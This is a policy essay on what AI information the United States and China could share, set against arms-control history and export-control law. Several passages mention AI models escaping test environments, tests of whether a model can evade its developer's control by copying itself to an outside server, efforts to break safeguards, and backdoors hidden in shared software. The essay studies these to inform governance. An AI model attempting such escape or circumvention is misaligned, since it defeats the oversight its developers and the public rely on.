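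A large data centre is visible from space, so its location is hard to keep secret. Knowing its power supply, cooling and internal layout would help a saboteur more, and the owner cannot easily change these features. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist, argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that states with small nuclear forces find it harder to allow monitoring without compromising their security. The same should hold for a country with only a few sites able to train frontier models, because a rival could cripple its programme by hitting one or two.

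A side that is behind in AI has reason to hide it because of how others might respond. Washington might tighten export controls, investors might sell, and partner governments might buy from the other side. The leader risks less by proving its lead, but doing so could alarm a rival that had thought the race was close.

### How AI differs from missiles

AI has several features that Coe and Vaynman associate with a severe trade-off. They write that warships should be easier to limit without inspectors than cyber weapons of similar power, because a warship is large and hard to mistake for anything else. The same AI model can write malware and help a student with homework. Testing whether it is safe also involves testing what it can attack.

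*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) considers whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look closely if they cannot tell the uses apart, and a close look reveals much else if the technology is deeply integrated. AI is probably among the hardest cases on both counts. A single cluster of chips may train next year's model, serve commercial customers and process military data, so an inspector checking the training could also learn about the other work.

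Private ownership adds a difficulty that missile inspections did not have, because AI companies worry about competitors at home as well as foreign adversaries. OpenAI has reason to fear that anything it tells an official about its methods will reach Anthropic, even if it never reaches Beijing. Coe and Vaynman expected inspections to be easier at civilian-owned sites because these usually hold few military secrets. That reasoning applies less well to AI laboratories, where commercial secrets and strategic ones are often the same.

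Other features of AI make it easier to exchange information. The biggest training runs need buildings and power lines that satellites can see. Chinese developers already publish model weights that Americans would otherwise have to ask for. Most AI secrets lose their value much faster than a warhead design does, so a disclosure that would be reckless today may be harmless in a year. Companies also have experience letting outsiders test their systems. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before its launch, although all of these testers were friendly.

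The trade-off also depends on the purpose of the exchange. Coe and Vaynman analyse arms control deals, in which the monitoring side has to detect cheating, but a government that warns its rival about an escaped model does not have to prove that it has no others. The third premise is therefore much stronger for a treaty that caps AI development than for an emergency warning.

### American restrictions

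US restrictions now cover chips, models and technical knowledge. The newest, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies significant computing power. Companies already needed a licence to sell these chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, but a Chinese company could rent time on them in a third country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had advised that renting out computing power was not an export.

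"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about six months to supply the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Qwen3-235B, and about seven years for GPT-5. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to train a useful model, but the training would be too slow to compete at the frontier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked data centres.

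BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through third countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said more bluntly that the best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Neither the rule nor his reasoning prevents the two governments from exchanging information, because the rule applies to hardware and its use. But the rule does affect what Beijing will want to reveal. A Chinese official who described his country's largest training runs would also be telling Washington how well the controls were working, and perhaps where the chips had come from.

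Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule removed the specific export-control entry for model weights. The Biden administration had created that entry in January 2025, and the Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation containing it. But the government had already shown that it could restrict a model without using the entry.

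On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company shut off both models for all customers that day. This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence. It reviewed a demonstration and called the flaws that the model had found minor and already known. Anthropic had a commercial interest in restoring access, and the government did not publish its side.

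Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restriction in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reported that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The export restriction would not have prevented an official from telling China about a flaw. But it gives companies a reason to keep quiet about flaws even at home, since a report of one cost Anthropic more than two weeks of sales. If they do keep quiet, Washington will have less to share.

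American rules on technical knowledge reach further into ordinary research. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a person who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's country, and may need a licence. The regulations exempt published information and most university research intended for publication. An American laboratory may therefore need a licence to show a Chinese engineer a chip design, but not to share a published paper about it. An official exchange needs only paperwork, because the Commerce Department can license what the government decides to disclose. The rules are an obstacle for two companies that want to compare safety methods privately, whenever those methods include controlled technology.

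People seldom mention the Trade Secrets Act in this debate, but it is a more awkward obstacle than classification. The government can approve the release of its own classified information to a foreign government, but it does not own companies' secrets. The Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets that they learned through their work, unless another law authorises them to do so. An American official could tell Beijing that an unnamed model had escaped from its test environment, but she could not hand over the developer's description of how it had trained the model without the company's consent or new legal authority.

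American companies have also grown more protective because competitors can train models on their models' answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Outsiders cannot easily check the accusation, because Anthropic holds the account records. This technique, called distillation, does not require the model's weights, so even ordinary access can leak some capability. A government that shared thousands of full answers from a safety test might therefore be supplying training data, while a table of scores would be of little use for training.

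### Chinese restrictions

Chinese law gives officials wide power to keep AI information inside the country. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China's legislature revised in 2024, lists science and technology among the fields that can contain state secrets. The revision also added "work secrets", information that falls short of a state secret but could do harm if leaked. An official who is unsure whether a fact about a laboratory is secret has a strong reason to say nothing. But the law allows state bodies to give secrets to foreign organisations if they follow official procedures, so it does not prevent an exchange the leadership has approved.

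China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to classify their data by importance, and companies that want to send "important data" abroad must pass a security assessment. The law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. If a model running on Chinese servers attacked an American hospital, for example, the company holding the logs would need Beijing's approval before giving them to the FBI.

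China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers technical data as well as goods. Like the American deemed-export rule, it can apply when a Chinese citizen passes controlled material to a foreigner. It also authorises China to respond in kind to countries that misuse export controls against it. In August 2020 the government added content-recommendation algorithms and some speech technology to a separate catalogue of restricted technology exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. Chinese companies still publish the weights of their best models, a far larger disclosure than most governments would ask for, but Beijing could end the practice without passing a new law.

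Beijing appears to guard the people who work on AI more closely than model weights. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American officials might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. China's State Secrets Law already requires staff who handle secrets to get approval before going abroad. The reports describe informal instructions, however, so it is hard to know how many people these instructions cover or whether they still apply.

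None of this would stop an official delegation from travelling, but it could determine who goes, and an exchange of technical facts is worth little if the people who understand them cannot attend. It also weakens the conferences and private meetings where scientists from the two countries could find out what is worth exchanging.

In both countries, the government can authorise its own disclosures under existing law. The main legal exception is in the United States, where companies own most of the secrets and officials have limited power to disclose them. Chinese leaders can put more pressure on their companies, but American officials may find reports written under that pressure harder to believe.

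### The visits to biological weapons sites

A deal of the kind the claim recommends has failed before. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned the development and production of biological weapons but did not provide for verification, because the Soviet Union would not consider inspections on its territory. The Soviet government signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's main institutes, defected in October 1989, according to CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. Russia admitted the violation in 1992. According to another CISSM study, this is the only time a superpower has admitted to completely breaking an arms control treaty signed since the Second World War.

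American, British and Russian officials met in Moscow that September and agreed on a remedy. According to an American statement preserved by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut research funding by 30 per cent. It also promised access to its non-military biological sites at any time. Visitors could take samples, interview staff and make recordings, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

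Military sites were more sensitive, so the three governments left them to working groups, which would consider reciprocal visits on condition that everyone respected "confidential information". The groups would also consider a confidential, reciprocal exchange about past weapons programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

American and British officials visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. A British minister, asked about the visits in the late 1990s, gave the UK Parliament their dates but would not name the sites, citing the terms of the agreement. Russian teams visited American and British sites in return in early 1994, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The governments then failed to agree on rules for the military sites, and the talks faded out in the mid-1990s. No Western team had entered a military site under the agreement.

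The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes David Kelly, a British weapons expert who took part in the visits. He credited the process with producing evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the convention from 1975 to 1991. But he thought it had "failed dramatically" because Russia never fully accounted for the Soviet programme, or for the work it had inherited and continued. The Russian government now says that it has no biological weapons and conducts no illegal work on them, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

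Coe and Vaynman's trade-off explains part of this. Equipment that makes vaccine can also make anthrax, so inspectors had to look closely, but the military sites held other secrets. If Kelly was right, Russia was also hiding the activity the visits were meant to rule out. Visitors who were refused access could not easily tell which motive was behind it, because a guilty government and an innocent one would both have cited confidentiality. Reciprocity added to the suspicion. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and Britain had given up its offensive programme in the 1950s, so Western governments had little comparable to show in return. The Russians asked to see drug plants instead and treated them as possible weapons sites. The visits to Pfizer went badly, and the American drug industry later opposed routine inspections under the convention. AI companies would have at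 least as much reason to object, since rival states want their commercial secrets for military use too.

In the same years, Russia opened some of its most secret nuclear sites to its former enemies. Russia Matters (2017) describes a June 1992 agreement between Presidents Bush and Yeltsin under which the United States paid to destroy Soviet weapons or improve their security, and Russia let Americans into formerly closed cities. The two sides did not give each other matching access. Russia needed the money and had already acknowledged the weapons that the Americans came to help dismantle.

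## What could be shared, and under which matching limits

The claim's fourth premise is that matching limits can make disclosure tolerable and still leave each side enough information to check the other. This requires information that reassures a rival more than it strengthens that rival. The premise depends on information between two extremes, because some AI information is too harmless to reassure anyone and some is too revealing for any government to share.

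### Ranking the information

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways joint safety research could backfire. It could speed up dangerous AI for everyone, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues judge that verification research and common protocols, such as an agreed definition of an AI incident, carry less risk than most joint work. They think shared computing facilities and joint tests of models are harder, though they do not advise against them.

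Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, looked for subjects that private American and Chinese experts could safely discuss at unofficial meetings. They wanted to avoid both spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous systems and revealing how capable a country's systems already are. These are separate harms. For example, a rival that sees a system's score on a hacking test won't learn how to hack from it, but may learn how far ahead or behind its own systems are.

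The table ranks ten kinds of information from easiest to hardest to share. The ratings are rough judgements based on these two studies and more recent proposals, and they assume that the receiver believes what it is told.

| Information | How much it reassures | How much it helps a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic rules and contact points | A little | Hardly at all |
| Definitions of risks and incidents | A little | Hardly at all |
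| Reports of misuse by criminals or terrorists | A little, though they help both sides against a shared threat | A little, unless they include working attacks |
| Safeguards | Moderately | A little or a lot, depending on the technique |
| Testing methods | Moderately | A little for tests of escape from human control, a lot for tests of weapons skills |
| Compute totals | Moderately | Moderately, by showing the scale of a programme |
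| Test results | A lot | Moderately, by showing who is ahead |
| Access to unreleased models | A lot | A lot |
| Training methods | A little | A lot |
| Model weights | A lot | More than anything else |

Training methods are the worst thing to trade, because the same method can be used to train a model to act cautiously or recklessly. Countries give up little by sharing their rules, but most of these are already public. They can still be useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, and that Americans could learn from how it had worked.

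Experts disagree most about the items in the middle of the table. RAND, an American research organisation, thinks the United States may be safer avoiding all technical cooperation and discussing risk procedures and incident reporting instead. MacCarthy and Schonander would start their parallel exchange of tests and safety techniques with AI that could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Guest and Williams would withhold the technical details of tests for those dangers.

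In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from shortly before the May 2026 summit, Kyle Chan instead proposes that the two countries share limited reports of attempted misuse, including examples of what users typed, what the model answered, and what kind of group was behind the attempt. He also wants common, non-binding safety guidelines, so that a criminal cannot switch to whichever country's model has weaker safeguards.

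### A test that teaches what to build

A test of hacking skill usually consists of tasks, a program that scores each attempt, and instructions for getting the best performance out of the model. A developer can use the tasks and the scoring program to train a model by letting it try each task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. RAND warns that sharing such a test could therefore help China build the capability it was meant to detect. The instructions may also be valuable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which testers found useful and some developers later built into their products.

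This danger is easy to exaggerate for hacking, because competent engineers can write their own tasks. It is more serious for biological weapons, because a good answer key would have to record which steps are hard and how an expert gets past them, and few people know that.

Guest and Williams suggest sharing tests of whether a model could evade its developer's control, for example by copying itself to an outside server. A country could not easily use that ability against another country. Guest and Williams concede that the tests may still help developers, since a model that can copy itself unaided is probably good at other long tasks. Even so, this looks like the best testing method to share. The United States and China each have reason to want the other's models to stay under control, but each might be glad if the other measured its own cyber weapons poorly.

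The two governments could also keep their tests secret and exchange only the results. If Washington told Beijing only whether a new model had scored above or below an agreed level, it would reveal less about the American position than if it gave the exact score. But Beijing would not know how hard the tasks were, or whether the testers had tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability. Exchanging old tests that no longer need protecting would solve little, because once every leading model passes a test, the rival learns almost nothing from another pass.

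Even a description of safety work can reveal capability. Guest and Williams note that if a laboratory discloses that it has started testing for a particular danger, others may infer that its models have become capable of it. A sudden increase in precautions can have the same effect. Agreed limits could remove this clue by requiring both sides to report on the same list of dangers every six months, whether or not they had found anything. A report on biological weapons would then not suggest that something had changed. The voluntary exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander prefer lacks this protection because each side chooses what to raise and when.

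### A safeguard that improves performance

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at following ordinary instructions, and so more useful to a company or an army. RAND adds that the method can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. Withholding it would be pointless because researchers published it years ago and developers everywhere now use it, but the next such technique might begin as one company's secret.

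The performance benefit may also come later and unexpectedly. RAND says that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs. Such designs would especially help Chinese developers, who are short of chips.

Guest and Williams recommend techniques that are less likely to have this effect, including methods for detecting abnormal behaviour, discouraging a model from acquiring money or influence it does not need, and preventing accidents when several AI systems interact. Preventing such accidents is particularly suitable for joint work because American and Chinese systems will trade in the same markets and read each other's messages, and a developer in one country cannot make both systems safe.

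For techniques that do improve performance, whether to share depends largely on how soon the rival would discover them anyway. If Chinese researchers would need four more months, the United States loses four months of advantage by sharing but gains four months of safer Chinese models. RAND rightly replies that even a few months could matter a great deal if AI progress speeds up, but faster progress would also make an accident with a Chinese model more dangerous during those months. RAND's argument therefore supports secrecy only for someone who fears a stronger China more than an accident caused by Chinese carelessness.

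### Limits on an exchange

Negotiators could combine at least seven kinds of limit.

| Limit | Possible AI example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching categories | Both sides report on the same list of dangers | A category may be worth more to one side |
| Equal quantity | Each side hands over five test reports a year | Each can choose its least informative reports |
| Delay | Results follow six months after a test | They may arrive too late to prevent harm |
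| Aggregation | A national total replaces figures for each model | The total can hide the model that matters |
| Named recipients | One office in each capital receives the reports | That office may be unable to act alone |
| No onward use | The receiver may use a report for defence but not to train models | Breaches are hard to detect |
| Suspension | Either side may stop if the other does | Neither can take back what it has shared |

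A government can enforce the first four limits itself by controlling what it sends. Restrictions on recipients and use depend on the other side's good faith once it has the information. This is a problem because, in DiGiovanni and Clifton's bargaining models, a promise about use made disclosure safe. Negotiators therefore have a reason to rely as much as they can on limiting what is sent.

The Open Skies Treaty let members photograph one another's territory from unarmed planes, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, as Bucknall and colleagues describe. The host country could inspect the plane beforehand or insist on supplying its own. Because the cameras could not record small details, the host did not have to trust the visitors to ignore them.

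Chan's misuse reports show how the limits can conflict. He expects AI companies to use the reports to improve their detection systems, which they could not do if only governments could see them. The rule would have to let companies use the reports to block attacks but forbid them to train on the examples, and Washington would have little chance of catching a Chinese laboratory that broke it. It would be better to describe the attackers' behaviour and leave out the model's harmful answers. Companies could still look for the pattern but would learn much less from the report.

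### What "equal" means between unequal rivals

The same rule can require very different disclosures from each country. Suppose each government had to report safety results for every model trained with more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On Epoch AI's estimates, the rule would cover OpenAI's GPT-5 but not Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which used about a tenth of the threshold. The United States would report on its best models, while China might have few to report. If the rule instead covered each country's three most capable models, both would report on the same number, but China's models would probably be several months behind the frontier models that the United States reported on.

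That might still be a fair exchange, because the two sides want different things. China would learn more about what AI can do, and the United States would learn whether China had a secret advantage. But neither could easily show its own critics that it had received as much as it gave.

Open weights further complicate the comparison of what each side has shared. Chinese officials could say that their companies have already disclosed far more than American ones, and that the United States should now do the same. American officials could answer that those companies published their models for commercial reasons, and that the United States owes nothing in return for information that is already public. The two governments could resolve this by counting only information that the other side cannot obtain by itself, such as tests of unreleased models. China would then get no credit for its openness,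 but it would not have to give anything extra because of it. China might reasonably want something more, since its testers cannot examine closed American models at full strength. Correcting that imbalance would mean giving Chinese institutions access to American models, which MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep off the agenda because it is politically impossible in Washington.

### Missile data from SALT II to New START

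The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar problems when they began exchanging data on their nuclear forces. Their first agreement on strategic weapons, SALT I of 1972, introduced the idea that each side could use its own satellites to check the other's compliance, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). The negotiators worked largely from American estimates of Soviet forces, because Soviet generals did not want to supply their own figures.

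For SALT II, signed in June 1979, both governments supplied figures. Vladimir Semyonov, a Soviet negotiator, reportedly said that the exchange had repealed 400 years of Russian history. The United States declared 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, 656 for submarine missiles and 573 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union declared 1,398, 950 and 156 in the same categories. The totals were 2,283 and 2,504, so only the Soviet Union was above the treaty's first ceiling of 2,400.

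The declarations gave a single number for each category and nothing about how well the weapons worked. American intelligence probably learned little from them, since it had already counted the silos by satellite. But they gave both sides an agreed baseline, so later arguments could be about changes in the forces rather than how to count them. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both countries said they would respect its main limits. The United States abandoned those limits in 1986.

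SALT II dealt less successfully with telemetry, the stream of measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. A rival that intercepts these signals can work out how much the missile carries and how many warheads it releases. The treaty allowed each side to encrypt these signals unless that impeded verification. The Americans soon complained that Soviet encryption impeded verification. When the Soviets asked which signals they needed, the Americans would not say, because the answer would have revealed what they could intercept. A rule that depends on what the other side needs to know may be impossible to apply if those needs are secret.

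The START treaty, signed in 1991, replaced this with a much simpler rule. With a few exceptions, each country had to broadcast all its telemetry without encryption. After each test, it also had to hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. This exposed a lot about missile performance, and both governments accepted it because START limited the number of warheads and the total weight that missiles could carry. The treaty came into force in 1994, and its rules on telemetry lasted until it expired in 2009.

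The rule was the same for both countries, but by the 2000s Russia was testing new missiles while the United States was mostly firing old types, so Russia revealed more with each recording it shared. New START, which came into force in 2011, therefore had a smaller exchange. The two countries would share telemetry from the same number of launches, at most five a year, and the country that carried out the tests chose which ones. They could encrypt the rest. This was acceptable because New START no longer limited missile weight and its inspectors checked the number of warheads directly, so the telemetry exchange served more to show openness than to check compliance.

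Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two sides kept exchanging notifications about the movement and status of their weapons, and the total had passed 25,000 by early 2023. In February of that year Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, blaming Western support for Ukraine. The United States then withheld its own data in stages, and from June it stopped sending most notifications and telemetry. This avoided one-sided disclosure but did not bring Russia back, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

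Missile data was easier to verify than AI data would be. The United States could compare a Russian recording with the signals its own ships and aircraft had picked up during the same flight, so forging a recording would have been risky. No one outside a laboratory would have a comparable record of its test results. Governments could copy START's limits on categories and quantity fairly easily, but without some independent check they would have to take each other's data on trust.

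### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off the weapon without a code. It then told the Soviet Union about them and asked for nothing in return, since a Soviet weapon that a rogue officer could not fire was safer for Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues, citing research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, say this was possible because the early locks were so simple that American officials could explain the basic design without revealing how the weapon worked.

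The Soviet Union later used coded locks too, although it is hard to know how much the American disclosure contributed. The episode is evidence against the word "only" in the claim, because the United States reduced a shared risk by giving away a safety technique, with no matching disclosure and no agreement on use. But the disclosure did not make the risk *checkable*, because the United States had no way to check whether the Soviet Union had installed the locks.

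The United States never managed to share the locks with China in the same way. RAND says that circumstances tended to favour sharing, and attributes the failure to the lack of earlier contact between the two countries' experts. But Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory Los Alamos, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the two countries cooperated on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon after their political opening in the early 1970s, with China "eager to learn". The weapons laboratories, however, began a formal exchange only in 1994, and it ended in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

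The technology had changed too. Later locks were part of the weapon's internal electronics, so useful advice would have required each side to discuss its warhead designs. AI safeguards could become hard to share for the same reason. An engineer can describe a simple filter for dangerous requests in a paragraph, but a safeguard that depends on how a developer trained the model is much harder to explain without revealing the training methods.

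Contacts can also disappear after years of work. In 2016 the two governments opened a joint centre for nuclear security training outside Beijing. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on the subject, though experts from both countries held an unofficial dialogue at the centre in July 2026.

American officials had a different worry about Pakistan. They feared that better locks would make its leaders confident enough to keep their weapons closer to readiness, which might increase the overall danger. RAND applies this reasoning to AI, suggesting that a Chinese army with more reliable models might give them more important military tasks before they were reliable enough. This is a reason to ask what a rival will do with a safeguard, but it is too broad to be a general rule against sharing them, since it would also count against making American models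 safer.

### Trading technology for restraint

A leading state might offer technology in return for something more valuable than information, such as a rival staying out of a dangerous race. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leader could achieve this by sharing some of its discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and inspects them to check that they are not building weapons.

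In the model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Doing research lowers a state's payoff by 1 unit and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each new discovery at the frontier has some chance of leading to transformative AI, a breakthrough that brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to acting without a deal, which usually means racing.

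In one of the paper's examples, each period has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of leading to transformative AI. A discovery is worth 0.9 units a period to the leader if only the leader has it, and 0.45 to each state if it is shared. With a discount factor of 0.95, the leader loses about 0.45/0.05, or 9 units in all, by sharing one discovery. Winning the race instead of losing it is worth 5 units a period, or 100 in all. The leader will share if the laggard is close enough to threaten the leader's chance of winning.

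| Initial gap | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Would stop | Would share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would stop | Prefers not to share | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. If losing is less harmful, so that winning is worth only 40 units more than losing, the laggard will accept a deal at any gap but the leader will not offer one. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal possible. The effect also depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up or accepts a deal, but if they are worth too much, no gap will prevent a race.

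Paying the laggard to stay out of the race would sometimes work less well than sharing technology with it. With payments, the gap grows until the laggard is so far behind that the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to return to the race.

The trade can also speed up a race. In one version of the model, the laggard can accept the leader's discoveries while continuing its research in secret. It may then win, and if the research fails, it is no further behind than when it signed. The deal can still hold if transformative AI is likely to take a long time, or if accidents are frequent or severe enough to deter the laggard. Otherwise the leader would be helping a competitor. In the example above, one state working alone has a 4 per cent chance of reaching transformative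 AI in each period. If the other caught up and both worked at the frontier, the chance would rise to 6.4 per cent, and the average wait would fall from 25 periods to about 16.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected to giving up an option that the great powers kept, and the final treaty promised these countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. Some historians doubt that Washington saw this as a trade. Roughly 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today. Alliances and other pressures, not just the treaty, have held countries back.

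There is evidence that nuclear aid sometimes backfired. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Stafford and Trager cite several studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of these studies also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's test, most major suppliers made their help conditional on such commitments. Aid seems to have been most dangerous where the recipient had promised little in return.

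The United States and China would find it hard to reach a deal of this kind. Beijing would have to let the United States reach transformative AI first, and nothing Chinese leaders have said suggests they would. Washington would have to hand over technology it now withholds through export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander reject even a smaller trade, in which China would get better chips in return for restricting its open models. Nobody knows whether a gap of a few months corresponds to one discovery in the model or to three, which is a further difficulty.

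The deal would also leave the leader free to continue. It would reduce the number of states running dangerous experiments from two to one, which helps if each experiment carries a similar risk. It would help much less if the greatest danger is the final breakthrough itself, whoever makes it. Stafford and Trager accept that for the most dangerous technologies a complete ban on some research may be better. China would then also have to check that the United States was obeying the ban.

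## Warning a rival about an AI incident

Washington and Beijing have shown no interest in trading technology for restraint, but in September 2026 they agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. This is the only form of partial exchange that both governments have accepted. It requires fairly little of them, because a warning concerns something that has already gone wrong, often in the receiver's own country, and the sender need not describe how its model works. But the two governments have published almost nothing about how the warning channel would operate. If no warning came through it in an emergency, they could become more suspicious of each other than if they had never agreed to it.

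### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A senior director at the US National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China valued the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks had done, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", as Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Talks open window for cooperation*.

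They did not meet again. Asia Society notes that the channel and the State Department post both ended with the change of US administration. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two countries then went more than two years without official talks on AI.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no agenda. On 20 September, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met Vice Premier He Lifeng's team in Manhattan and proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

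By the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The texts they published separately are so similar on AI that officials had probably negotiated the wording. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries had "established" a dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". In Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides "agree on the establishment" of a dialogue and will hold the next exchange "in November 2026". In both texts, the governments promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese text also mentions a planned separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries.

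More importantly, the American text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". According to the points reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies", without specifying which ones. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference is harmless as long as Washington uses the new term for everything that others call AI, but a government that wanted to avoid sending a warning could argue that a runaway program of ordinary ability was not superintelligent.

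Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what kind of notice each side would give. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He has also said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

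Bessent planned to discuss the channel with He in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Before the meeting, Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) observed that talks between Bessent and He had yet to produce much. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more "communication and coordination" on AI safety but does not mention the channel. Bessent returned with the unwritten understanding on human control of military decisions. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

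None of these accounts shows whether the promised November exchange took place. Bessent and He may have held it in private, and a summary of a leaders' meeting would not necessarily cover a meeting between their officials. The leaders planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. Trade may take up most of their time there, because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

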